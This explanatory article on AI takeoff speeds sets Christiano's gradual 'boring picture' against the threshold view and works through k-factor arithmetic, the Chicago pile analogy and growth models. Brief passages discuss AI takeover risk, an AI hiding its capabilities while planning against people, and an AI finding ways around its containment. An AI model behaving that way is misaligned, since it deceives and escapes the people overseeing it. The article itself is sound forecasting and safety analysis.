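# The "boring picture" of AI takeoff: forecasting its speed from the pace of human-driven research

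## What is the "boring picture" of AI takeoff?

AI *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond human ability. Researchers' guesses about how long it will last range from hours to decades. The "boring picture" is the view that AI speeds up AI research gradually, as one more input to ordinary research, and that no decisive event starts takeoff. On this view, the pace at which people have been improving AI is a fair guide to how fast takeoff will go. The name comes from a 2022 comment on the forum LessWrong by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had earlier led the work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) at OpenAI.

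In the rival view, the threshold picture, takeoff begins when AI's improvement of AI becomes self-sustaining. From then on, the speed of takeoff has little to do with the earlier pace of human research. Christiano attributed this view to Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague there.

Both pictures involve *recursive self-improvement*, meaning that AI helps make better AI, which then helps more. Early writers often imagined a "seed AI", a small, clean program that understands and rewrites its own code. Many people now use the term "recursive self-improvement" more loosely. One participant in the discussion of *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* calls it a continuum, and notes that some people already count Claude Code, an AI programming tool that writes most of the code for its own improvement,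 as an early and partial case. People are still involved in that process, and how much their involvement must shrink before the term fully applies is a matter of taste.

The *human-driven rate* is the pace of AI progress when people do nearly all the research, and it is the baseline for measuring any acceleration. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra uses a similar unit for technology in general. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human-driven pace, scientists' and engineers' fields would make in each calendar year if AI could do all their intellectual work. People who expect a fast takeoff think that centuries' worth of progress could arrive within months or even days. Those who expect a "slow" one still think the world would become unrecognisable within years, and many sceptics about AI risk expect nothing that could be called a takeoff.

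### A yardstick for speed

It is hard to say when an AI becomes "superintelligent", so Christiano proposed in 2018 to measure takeoff by economic growth. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if no such four-year doubling comes first. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that world output now doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of just under 3% a year. A four-year doubling needs about 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would be an economic upheaval.

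In 2021 Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff in this sense at roughly 30%, and the chance of the more extreme kind that Yudkowsky expected at perhaps 10 to 20%. He had designed the test so that a fast takeoff would break with all historical precedent, but this turned out to be slightly wrong. Kokotajlo, in a review for the research group AI Impacts, searched estimates of past world output for doublings that did not follow an earlier doubling over a period four times as long, and found a couple around the beginnings of agriculture. Christiano accepted the correction, though he doubted that the ancient figures would hold up.

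A less obvious weakness of the test is that steady progress, with no sudden jump, can also fail it. In a later comment under *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, Christiano considered a simple case in which AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so total output is AI output plus human output. Suppose human output is one unit and AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a year when AI output goes from one unit to three, raising the total from two units to four. Over the previous four years, AI output rose from almost nothing to one unit, so the total went from about one unit to two. A little ordinary growth makes that a full doubling, and takeoff narrowly counts as slow. If AI output quadruples every year instead, the one-year doubling starts when AI produces only half as much as people do. The economy has grown by only about half in the preceding four years,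 so takeoff counts as fast.

In the same comment, Christiano raised the 30% to between 40 and 50%. He put almost all of that probability on worlds close to the boundary between slow and fast takeoff. His probability for the really abrupt scenarios had fallen below 10%.

### The 2022 comment

The boring picture got its name in a comment responding to *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, a June 2022 post by Soares and Bensinger. Soares was tired of hearing that MIRI's old interest in the subject showed poor judgement. Soares and Bensinger argued that around 2008 many people thought AI could never get far past human ability, or that growth would carry on as usual if it did, and that recursive self-improvement was a sound argument against them. They had since changed their minds on one point, conceding that people might "fumble their way" to an AI that could do extraordinary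 things before it did much self-improvement.

Christiano accepted that AI would eventually far surpass people. He objected that the post did not address the actual disagreement, which was about why AI should be so good at improving AI in particular. He listed his own expectations and those he attributed to Yudkowsky and Soares.

| | Boring picture | Threshold picture |
|---|---|---|
| AI research as a task | One human activity among many. AI overtakes people at it at roughly the time it overtakes them at other work | AI can do some things and not others, and does the things it can do far better, faster and more cheaply than people |
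| Course of automation | Piece by piece, while people still add value in the remaining parts. Research accelerates over years | Early systems improve parts of their own design, gain quickly, then run into diminishing returns because the rest is human work |
| Start of the rapid phase | No particular event | AI can improve enough of its own design to keep accelerating without people. A single innovation may be enough to tip it over |
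| Speed after that | Continuous with the human-driven rate | Very short compared with the timescale of human research |
| The world just before | AI is already doing startling things elsewhere, and AI research is a large part of the economy | Much like the present, with people doing most research |
| Who gets the improvements | They spread between firms, as research results do now | They look unlike present research and stay in the lab where they arise |

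The boring picture allows for uneven progress across tasks. Christiano guessed that AI would be superhuman at between 15% and 60% of tasks before it was superhuman at AI research, a range he said was made up. He denied that AI would become superhuman at AI research long before everything else. He traced the opposite expectation to Yudkowsky's older writing, which held that people are bad programmers for their general level of intelligence because the brain has no "codic cortex" to perceive code as the visual cortex perceives shapes. A machine with such a cortex might improve quickly at programming while remaining ordinary at other things. The systems of 2022 gave little sign of this. They had learned to program from human code, in human styles and with human tools, and were improving at it about as fast as at other things.

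Christiano offered the threshold list as his best-guess reconstruction. Soares replied that his expectation of sudden change did not rest mainly on recursive self-improvement.

Two sentences in the comment carry the theory, and they contain separate claims that could be true or false independently.

Yudkowsky had used the letter *k* for the average number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible, so a process with *k* above 1 sustains itself. Christiano thought that returns would already be increasing, with *k* above 1 and growth speeding up, long before anything dramatic happened. If so, *k* rising above 1 cannot be the event that starts takeoff.

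In the boring picture, AI's share of the research effort also starts small and grows at an increasing rate, so there should be a period when AI helps noticeably with AI research without dominating it. Christiano described AI progress as "slow-but-accelerating relative to human abilities".

The last is the forecasting claim, that one can predict the speed of takeoff from how fast AI improves while people are doing the research. This claim needs more support than the other two, because a process can accelerate smoothly and still run far faster than anyone would guess from its early years. Christiano had supplied the missing step in the discussion of his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky. If AI systems get steadily better at making AI progress without human help, they take over from people at about the time when they can do the job as fast as people can. If they had been much faster by then, they would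 have taken over sooner. So at the handover, AI improves itself about as fast as people had been improving it.

Suppose people working alone need a year to make some advance. When AI adds a hundredth of the human effort, the advance still takes nearly a year. When AI adds as much effort as people do, it takes about six months, assuming that doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress. Progress may speed up steeply after that, but it starts from a timescale of months. This reasoning fails if AI goes from useless to overwhelming at AI research in one step, because then there is no period of rough equality from which to estimate the speed of takeoff.

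In 2018, Christiano argued that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied, in a passage Astral Codex Ten reproduces, that "before" might mean a month or an hour, and that Christiano was assuming years without saying so. That seems a fair reply to the claim alone, since the order of events doesn't tell us how far apart they are. Christiano estimates the gap from the pace of human-driven research, so the boring picture depends heavily on that pace.

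### Neither slow nor safe

"Boring" describes the mechanism of takeoff, which could still be fast. In the same 2022 comment, Christiano wrote that growth models and trend extrapolation give a reasonable probability of a fast takeoff by the doubling test, but make it very unlikely that takeoff would last only weeks or that a small team would bring it about. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, an essay from the same month, he argued that most people wildly overestimate how long AI will take to go from having a large impact on the world to transforming it beyond recognition. He thought years more likely than decades, with a real chance of months. In a later post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander compared this combination of continuity and speed to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous but which you still wouldn't want to ski down.

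A gradual mechanism does not imply a good outcome. The first point of agreement with Yudkowsky listed in the 2022 essay is that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. Christiano's recent statements are starker. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he began a lecture in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of a high risk of AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems pursue goals of their own and people can no longer stop them. Nichols (2026), covering the same visit in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, reports that Christiano expects AI itself to accelerate progress. In an interview a few days later (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he put the chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year at one in three, if nobody slows development down.

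### Why the dispute matters

The two pictures differ in how much warning we should expect. According to Astral Codex Ten, if weaker systems transform the economy before the strongest ones arrive, governments and companies will see that something enormous is under way, and researchers can test systems slightly below human level and learn from what goes wrong, but no single actor will control the outcome. In a sudden takeoff, researchers must develop safety methods in advance, without trial and error, and whoever first builds such a powerful system may control everything that follows.

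Yudkowsky doubts that even smooth progress would give visible warning, for two reasons. Regulators may keep useful AI off the market, so that its effects never show in output figures. And an AI that is planning to act against people has a motive to hide how capable it is. Christiano responds to the second concern that developers constantly train AI systems to do impressive things, and that this training works against any system that holds back. But he accepts in his 2022 essay that there may be no strong consensus about the danger until it is already serious. According to Alexander, Raymond Arnold, who writes as Raemon, thinks a gradual takeoff may be more frightening than a sudden one, because events may overturn any careful plan before anyone can carry it out.

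The other practical question is whether alignment work on present systems carries over to later ones. Christiano raised it in the comment itself because Yudkowsky and Soares had long doubted the value of such work. If AI crosses a threshold and then rebuilds itself in unfamiliar ways, methods developed on today's neural networks may be useless when they are needed. If AI research continues much as it does now, the task is to align the systems doing the research and the systems they are building, and both should resemble systems that people have already studied. Christiano also expected AI to help, arguing in the 2022 essay that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it should also be able to greatly speed up alignment research.

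Christiano takes only limited comfort from this. He agrees with Yudkowsky that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, and disagrees only that they can learn nothing from experiments beforehand. Companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure won't force them to solve it in time.

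## What does the threshold "k above 1" mean, and what does it predict?

The idea that machines could improve machines in a runaway process predates the *k* notation. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, published the classic version in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, and Good argued that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

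Good argued that each machine could design a better successor, but he didn't specify how much better it would be or how long each step would take. If each gain is only half as large as the one before, the gains add up to just twice the first one, and the explosion stops almost at once. The philosopher David Chalmers later named the missing premise the "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in a machine's intelligence must produce an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

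### The debate of 2008

In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated this with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, in a long exchange of blog posts. They republished the posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves its own abilities very quickly.

Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that plans to use its tools to improve its tools until it can take over the world economy. Tools help improve other tools, and Hanson agreed that a set of them sometimes enters a "storm" of mutual improvement. But these storms usually run out quickly, and he counted no more than three in history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

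Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers were unusually good tools for making better tools. Engelbart's team built a working hypertext system and in 1968 gave the first public demonstration of the computer mouse. If any small group could become dominant by improving its own tools, this one looked well placed to do it, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

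Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak to count. He suggested that human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not partly because they differed in "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the term, and saw no reason AIs should accumulate advantages faster than human teams with good tools.

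On 1 December Yudkowsky argued, according to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, that a process capable of improving other processes should either "flatline" or "FOOM" when applied to itself, and that progress at anything like a human pace was extremely unlikely. In another post from the debate, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he acknowledged that reinvesting the interest on bonds creates a genuine, sustained feedback loop, but an extremely weak one that would take a long time to have much effect. This example is hard to reconcile with a choice between flatlining and exploding, because the loop sustains itself but is still slow.

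### Fizzle, combustion and explosion

Five years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to put the dispute in economic terms by asking how large a return an AI gets when it invests its intelligence in becoming more intelligent. To illustrate the question, he borrowed *k* from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of neutrons that one neutron produces by splitting atoms. He then described three possible futures along a spectrum.

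In the "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below 1. Many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing power for each further step in performance, so an AI that invests *w* units of work might get back only the natural logarithm of *w*. If *w* is 1,000, the return is about 6.9 units. Reinvesting those raises the return by about 0.1%, and further reinvestment adds almost nothing.

In the "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1, as Yudkowsky thought it had been for the world economy over many decades of roughly exponential growth. AI's share of the world's thinking starts small and grows, and growth speeds up gradually. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had predicted that the world economy would eventually take between a month and a year to double.

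Yudkowsky expected an "intelligence explosion", which requires *k* well above 1 on short timescales. In this scenario, an AI rewrites its own software, or buys or steals time on existing servers, and becomes vastly more capable before anyone has built a new chip factory.

### The arithmetic

Suppose people make one improvement to an AI system, and it leads on average to *k* further improvements by the AI. Those lead to *k*² more, and so on. If *k* is below 1, the total is

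1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1/(1 − *k*).

At *k* = 0.5, each human improvement leads to two improvements in total, counting itself. At *k* = 0.9, it leads to ten, nine of them made by AI. Once these chains of improvements have had time to play out, *k* is the share of all improvements that AI makes. At *k* = 0.9, progress would still die away without people, but it is ten times as fast as they would manage alone.

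Above 1 the sum has no limit, and each round of improvements is *k* times as large as the last. How fast this happens in calendar time depends on the *generation time*, which is how long one trip round the loop takes, from an improvement to the improvements that it leads to. With both numbers fixed,

doubling time = generation time × ln 2 / ln *k*.

| *k* | Generations per doubling | Generation of a day | Generation of a month | Generation of a year |
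|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 70 | 10 weeks | 6 years | 70 years |
| 1.1 | 7.3 | 1 week | 7 months | 7 years |
| 1.5 | 1.7 | 41 hours | 7 weeks | 21 months |
| 2 | 1 | 1 day | 1 month | 1 year |

We can't tell how fast a process grows from *k* passing 1 unless we also know the generation time. A process with *k* = 1.01 and a generation of a day doubles in ten weeks, while one with *k* = 2 and a generation of a year takes a year to double. If the generation time stays constant, growth is only exponential, even when generations are very short. Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that progress then cannot reach infinity at a finite date, however quickly the improvements grow.

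In the discussion of Christiano's 2022 comment, a commenter answered a question about what *k* stood for. They added that the model was probably too simple to be meaningful in practice, since "even very weak systems" can have *k* above 1, and that the interesting question is what kind of improvement a system makes and how long it takes. This fits Christiano's claim that *k* would exceed 1 well before takeoff. Under the formula, a weak system that takes a year to find eleven small improvements for every ten it already has is past the threshold, but it needs about seven years to double its output.

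Objecting in 2021 to Christiano's claim that mediocre self-improvement would come before the excellent kind, Yudkowsky pointed out that a multiplication factor of 0.999 behaves very differently from one of 1.001. He is right about the long run. If people contribute one improvement per generation, the process with a factor of 0.999 levels off at 1,000 improvements per generation, while the one with a factor of 1.001 grows without limit. But crossing the threshold makes little difference at first. After 100 generations the two processes are making about 95 and 105 improvements per generation. After 700 generations, which is 58 years if a generation takes a month, they are making about 500 and 1,000.

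### The Chicago pile

On 2 December 1942 the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team started the first human-made self-sustaining nuclear reaction, in a stack of uranium and graphite bricks in a rackets court at the University of Chicago. Each extra uranium brick had raised *k* by giving neutrons more atoms to hit before they escaped. Rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, held *k* below 1 until the team was ready.

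Fermi's team pulled the last control rod out in stages. According to Atomic Archive's *Time Out for Lunch*, the counters nearly jammed at 2:50 p.m. and the recording pen ran off the graph paper, but the pile was still below the threshold. At 3:20 they pulled the rod out another six inches, and the count rose and levelled off again. Five minutes later Fermi ordered it out another foot and announced that this time the trace would keep climbing.

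The levelling off follows from the amplification formula. Stray neutrons keep entering the pile, much as people keep adding improvements to an AI, and below the threshold the pile multiplies them by 1/(1 − *k*). This multiple grows without limit as *k* approaches 1, while its reciprocal, 1 − *k*, falls steadily to zero, so people can work out where the threshold lies by measuring the amplification. The official history of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, records that measurements during construction let the team predict the critical point this way. If AI followed the same pattern, progress would run at several times the human-driven rate before *k* reached 1, and people could notice the speedup.

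The warning takes time to develop, though. At *k* = 0.9, amplification takes about 22 generations to reach 90% of its final level. If *k* rises from 0.5 to 1.1 in fewer generations than that, most of the amplification won't appear before *k* passes 1. Slow generations would also delay the growth that follows, so crossing the threshold without warning need not lead to an abrupt takeoff.

With the rod out, *k* was 1.0006. According to Yudkowsky, the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut the pile down after 28 minutes. At that *k*, one doubling takes about 1,160 generations. An average generation must therefore have lasted about a tenth of a second, which is surprisingly long because a splitting atom releases most of its neutrons almost instantly.

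About 0.6% of the neutrons set the pace of the whole reaction because they are released late. They come from the fragments of split atoms, which may take seconds to release them. The other neutrons, known as prompt neutrons, had a *k* of only 0.9946 by themselves, so each late neutron started a chain that died out after reaching a total of about 185 neutrons. On average, about 1.1 of those were new late neutrons, and the reaction could not continue until they were released.

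Yudkowsky calculates that if the prompt neutrons alone had had a *k* of 1.0006, the pile's reaction rate would have doubled every tenth of a second. That is 1,200 times as fast as it actually doubled, with the same *k*, because each generation would have been shorter. Growth that took 28 minutes would have taken less than a second and a half, and nobody could have pushed the rod back in time. An early Los Alamos report, *Controlled Production of an Explosive Nuclear Chain Reaction*, likewise says that all reactors built up to then depended partly on late neutrons, which made them easy to control.

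This example supports the boring picture less than it first seems to, because a pile has a second threshold, at a *k* of about 1.006. Above it, prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction without the late ones, the average generation shrinks from a tenth of a second to less than a ten-thousandth, and the reaction becomes explosive. In Yudkowsky's third scenario, the AI is likewise "prompt critical". Some ways of improving AI are slow, such as building chip factories, and others are fast, such as rewriting software. The slow ones set the pace unless the fast ones can sustain themselves, in which case the pace may change abruptly even though *k* has barely moved. The threshold that would matter for takeoff is therefore *k* above 1 from the fast improvements alone.

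### Why Yudkowsky expected a sharp change

Yudkowsky had two main reasons for expecting large returns. The first was that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so brains apparently did not become exponentially harder to improve. (He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified".) The second was that people have never been able to use their gains to improve their own brains. Progress in farming, science and computing has compounded for a long time, but human neurons are no faster and no better wired. An AI could use its gains to get more hardware, run faster and improve the algorithms it thinks with, so he expected its growth to be much steeper than growth in human history.

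In the threshold picture, the explosion starts suddenly because early gains stall at the parts of the design that only people can improve, until one innovation lets the AI keep improving itself without human help. Suppose this innovation raises *k* from 0.6 to 1.2. Before it, each human improvement led to a total of 2.5 improvements, including itself, which is useful but hardly alarming. Afterwards, the number of improvements doubles in fewer than four generations. If a generation takes a day, people have less than four days between doublings.

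The expectation made more sense for the kind of AI that Yudkowsky had in mind. Soares and Bensinger recall that no method of building AI worked very well in 2003, so it was reasonable to guess that researchers would have to understand intelligence first. Anyone who did could write a seed AI and let it do the rest. Such a program might lack one essential part, but it is harder to see what that part would be in a large neural network that nobody designed in detail. Soares wrote in the 2022 discussion that self-improvement is easier to start in a clean mind than in "a huge opaque model". He also suspected that he or Yudkowsky had confused the self-improvement threshold with other thresholds, which need a separate argument.

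In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky sketched a scenario that fits modern AI better. A company uses an AI on a dozen internal projects, where it tentatively helps to build smaller AIs. The company then sets the next version to work on itself. The result is noticeably better at building AIs, so the excited developers give it ten times the computing power, and it produces something far more general. Yudkowsky stressed that this was only one possibility, meant to show that an earlier system can contain 95% of a later system's code without having anywhere near 95% of its effect on the world.

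Yudkowsky made the same point with the Chicago pile. Christiano had argued that incredibly powerful AI would come after merely very powerful AI. Yudkowsky said that an almost critical pile also came before the first critical one, but only "one hour earlier."

The hour, though, reflects how fast Fermi's team chose to pull out a rod. The rod controlled *k* directly, and they could have taken a week to withdraw it. The equivalent for AI is how quickly research raises *k*, which depends largely on people until AI does most of that research. Yudkowsky's example would carry over if a single discovery could raise *k* for AI the way pulling the rod out another foot raised it for the pile. Christiano denies that one could. He argues that an AI much faster than people at research would have taken over the research sooner, and this applies whenever AI's research ability has improved gradually enough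 for people to see the intermediate steps.

Yudkowsky also argued that Fermi was safe because he understood neutrons. If Fermi had only extrapolated the graph, or had kept adding bricks to see what would happen, he might have destroyed part of Chicago. Someone who didn't know the physics could not have learned from the pile's earlier behaviour how short the prompt generations were. This counts against extrapolating a trend in *k* past the point where the fast loop takes over. In AI research, people can at least time the fast loop directly, by measuring how long it takes to have an idea, write the code and run the experiment.

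### How far the analogy goes

Yudkowsky said in a footnote that he was not arguing by analogy and only wanted to start with a simple process. He also said that AI looks harder to contain than uranium, because an AI that pursues a goal may find a way around whatever is holding it back, while bricks do not push the cadmium rod back out.

The nuclear comparison concerns how a single pile goes from inert to highly reactive. In *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, Katja Grace (2015) of AI Impacts distinguishes this from the jump in explosive power between TNT and nuclear weapons, which by 1945 were 4,500 times as potent. That jump happened because chemical and nuclear reactions release energy on very different scales, with no natural source in between, and Grace sees no obvious counterpart in AI. Critical mass explains very little of the jump. Physicists discovered fission in 1938, less than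 seven years before the first bomb, so even if explosive power had climbed smoothly over those years, each year would have brought about a thousand years' worth of progress at the earlier rate.

A commenter on the 2021 discussion found a more basic problem. A nuclear pile has two variables, the amount of fissile material and the number of neutrons in flight. The material determines *k*. The neutrons multiply but don't add material, so *k* stays where the operators set it while the neutron count grows enormously. The simplest model of self-improvement has only one variable, intelligence, which both grows and determines *k*. Each gain adds to the AI's ability and also changes how easily the AI finds the next gain.

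Using a single variable removes much of what makes the pile seem sudden. At a fixed *k* above 1, a pile can hold very few neutrons or very many, so its reactivity is a poor guide to its current activity. With a single variable, the speed of improvement depends on the current level of ability. If that relationship is smooth, an AI slightly below any given level improves almost as fast as one slightly above it, and improvement must pass through moderate speeds before it becomes extremely fast, though it may pass through them quickly.

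The same commenter suggested fire as a better comparison, because a fire either has enough heat to keep burning or goes out. That restores a threshold, but the threshold depends on heat escaping, whereas improvements to software mostly stay. A better training method that an AI finds this year is still available next year, even if it leads to nothing else. Progress can still die down like a fire short of fuel, as the easy improvements run out and the remaining ones take more work. But a more capable AI is also better at finding improvements, so *k* and the generation time both change as AI improves, and the formulas that treat them as fixed hold only for short periods.

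## How can returns increase for years before a takeoff?

Money earning fixed interest grows exponentially, at the same percentage each year however large the sum becomes. With *increasing returns*, the growth rate itself rises as the level rises. A simple formula for this lets technology, *A*, improve at a speed of

Ȧ = *c* × *A*^(1+ε),

where Ȧ is the amount *A* gains per unit of time and *c* is a constant. If ε is zero, growth is exponential. If ε is above zero, each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^ε, so the doublings come faster and faster. They come so much faster that *A* passes every finite value by a definite date, at which the curve turns vertical. If the growth rate starts at *g*, that date is 1/(ε*g*) years away. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the date marks the latest point at which the formula could still apply.

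Suppose *A* initially grows at a continuous rate of 0.69 per year, which would double it every year if the rate stayed constant, and ε is 0.2. The curve turns vertical after about seven years. The first doubling takes eleven months, and each one after that is 13% shorter than the last. After 3.6 years, halfway to the vertical, the growth rate has only doubled. *A* is then 32 times its starting level, compared with 12 times if the growth rate had stayed constant. The growth rate reaches ten times its original value only when about nine months remain.

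Now suppose technology grows by 0.1% a year and ε is 1. Returns increase much more strongly, since every doubling of technology doubles the growth rate. But the first doubling takes 500 years, and the curve turns vertical only after 1,000. Over the first century, the growth rate rises from 0.1% to 0.11%, too little for people at the time to notice.

So a process can have increasing returns and still be slow for a very long time. This is the arithmetic behind Christiano's claim that *k* would be above 1 long before anything dramatic happened. It also supports his forecasting claim, because the time left before the curve turns vertical is inversely proportional to the current growth rate. But the time left depends just as much on ε, which is harder to observe. If *A* is currently growing at a rate that would double it in a year, the curve turns vertical after 14 years with an ε of 0.1, and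 after less than four with an ε of 0.4. In the first year, *A* would grow 2.05-fold with the lower ε and 2.25-fold with the higher one, and few measurements of AI progress are precise enough to distinguish the two.

### A million years of acceleration

The longest record of increasing returns is the size of the human population. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) used estimates going back a million years. Each growth rate below is the average from that year to the next estimate.

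| Year | Population | Growth per year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 125,000 | 0.0003% | 230,000 years |
| 5000 BC | 5 million | 0.03% | 2,100 years |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.06% | 1,200 years |
| 1700 | 610 million | 0.33% | 210 years |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.83% | 83 years |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% | 34 years |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% | 38 years |

Kremer explained the acceleration with two assumptions. An invention takes the same work to develop however many people use it, so if everyone has the same chance of inventing something, a larger population makes faster technological progress. And for most of history, technology limited how many people the land could feed, so better technology led to a larger population. Together, these assumptions imply that the population's growth rate is proportional to its size, which is the formula above with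 ε equal to 1.

The data fit this surprisingly well. The annual growth rate rose by about half a percentage point for each extra billion people, and population size alone accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates across 37 periods. The figures before 200 BC are shaky because they rest on archaeology and anthropology, but leaving them out barely changes the result. Kremer also found that, among societies with no contact with each other, those that started with larger populations had faster technological change.

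Although returns were increasing throughout, population growth did not stay above 0.2% a year until after 1650. The acceleration was also uneven: the world had slightly fewer people in 1400 than in 1200, after the Mongol invasions and the Black Death. Interruptions like these make it hard to forecast from a short stretch of data, even with the right formula. Between 800 and 1000, the population grew by 0.09% a year, which would put the point where the curve goes vertical in the 1970s. The growth rate doubled in the following century, which would move that point to about 1580.

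In 1960 three electrical engineers, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, extended a curve of this kind and concluded that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Kremer presumed they were joking. The population growth rate has been falling since the 1960s. In Kremer's model, technology eventually improves faster than the population can grow, so incomes rise, and at high incomes people have fewer children. Better technology then no longer leads to more inventors, and population growth stops accelerating.

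### Harder ideas and more researchers

Kremer's simple version assumes that a given number of people keeps improving technology by the same percentage each year. That is too generous, because research usually gets harder as it goes on. Charles Jones, an economist now at Stanford, proposed a law in 1995 that allows for this:

Ȧ = δ*L*^λ *A*^(1−β).

*L* is the number of researchers and δ is a constant that reflects how productive they are. The other two symbols represent two ways in which research can yield less than expected.

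The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. Researchers working at the same time try some of the same things and have to coordinate, so doubling their number less than doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times as many researchers.

The other exponent, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. People can discover each idea only once, and they tend to find the easy ones first. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples from AI research: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both brought large gains that can't be repeated. If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays fixed, each doubling of technology takes twice as long as the one before.

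Returns therefore diminish for a fixed research staff. Steady growth requires a growing staff, and under Jones's law the growth rate of technology settles at λ/β times that of the number of researchers. Tadepalli cites estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies have multiplied by about 2.3 or 2.4 a year since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The pace of human-driven AI progress over those years came from this rapid growth in staff, and a fixed staff would not have sustained it.

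Returns can still increase for the whole system if better technology leads to more research. For example, Kremer showed that even if each invention added a fixed amount to technology, rather than a fixed percentage, population growth would still rise with roughly the two-thirds power of population. Each inventor would contribute a smaller and smaller percentage, but the growing number of inventors would more than make up for it.

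*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) applies the same reasoning to an economy in which AI can do people's work. It uses an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that λ/β is about 0.32 for the American economy, which means that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by only 25%. But a company or country that can buy AI workers with its output can double its workers and machines as well as its research. If twice the workers and machines produce twice as much, output rises by a factor of 2 × 1.25, or 2.5. Each doubling of inputs then produces more than enough output to buy the next doubling, so growth speeds up.

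The argument leaves some room for error, because returns for the whole system increase as long as doubling the workers and machines raises output by at least 60%. It depends much more on the assumption that output can buy all the important inputs. Modern economies can turn output into more machines but not into more people. Erdil and Besiroglu use this to explain why growth accelerated for most of history and then levelled off in the twentieth century, though they acknowledge debate about how well such models fit the distant past.

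For AI, the loop can involve money as well as software. Better AI earns revenue and attracts investment, which pay for more researchers and chips, and those lead to better AI. This can start while people still do nearly all the research. In the narrower loop, AI improves its own software on a fixed stock of chips. No extra hardware offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, so returns increase only if λ is larger than β.

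### When AI does only part of the work

Until AI can do all of the research, the parts that people still do hold back the total. Suppose AI takes over half the work on a project and does it instantly. The other half takes as long as before, so the project finishes in half the time. In general, if a share *f* of the work becomes instant, total speed rises to at most

1/(1 − *f*).

Automating 50% of the work can at most double the original speed, and automating 80% can at most make it five times as fast. Amdahl's law, a 1967 rule from computer science, describes the same limit for a program running on many processors when some steps have to happen one after another. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to people working with AI, where the novel parts of a task limit the speedup in the same way.

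Making AI faster at the tasks it already does soon adds little. If AI does half the work at ten times human speed, the whole project goes 1.8 times as fast, and even infinite speed on that half would only make it 2 times as fast. Further gains have to come from automating new tasks. Suppose AI starts with none of the work and takes over a tenth of it each year, doing its share in negligible time. Research runs 1.1 times as fast after one year, 1.25 times after two, and 2 times after five. After eight years it runs 5 times as fast, and the ninth year doubles that to 10. Steady automation therefore speeds up research gradually for years, then sharply near the end.

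The rule requires people to spend the time they save on the remaining tasks, and it treats all the tasks as necessary in fixed proportions. Research is often more flexible. If experiments come to take almost no effort, a team can run many more of them and think less carefully about which ones to run.

Economists measure this flexibility with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. When σ is zero, the tasks must be done in fixed proportions. When it is between zero and 1, more of one task can partly make up for less of another, but all remain essential. Tadepalli's formula for the most research a team can produce, relative to people working alone, is (1 − *f*)^(−1/(1−σ)), which reduces to 1/(1 − *f*) when σ is zero. His central value for σ is 0.61, which makes this maximum much higher than it is when σ is zero.

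| Share of research tasks AI can do | Fixed proportions, unlimited AI labour | σ = 0.61, unlimited AI labour | σ = 0.61, ten times as much AI labour as human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.8 times | 1.7 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 5.9 times | 4.3 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 62 times | 9.9 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 370 times | 11 times |

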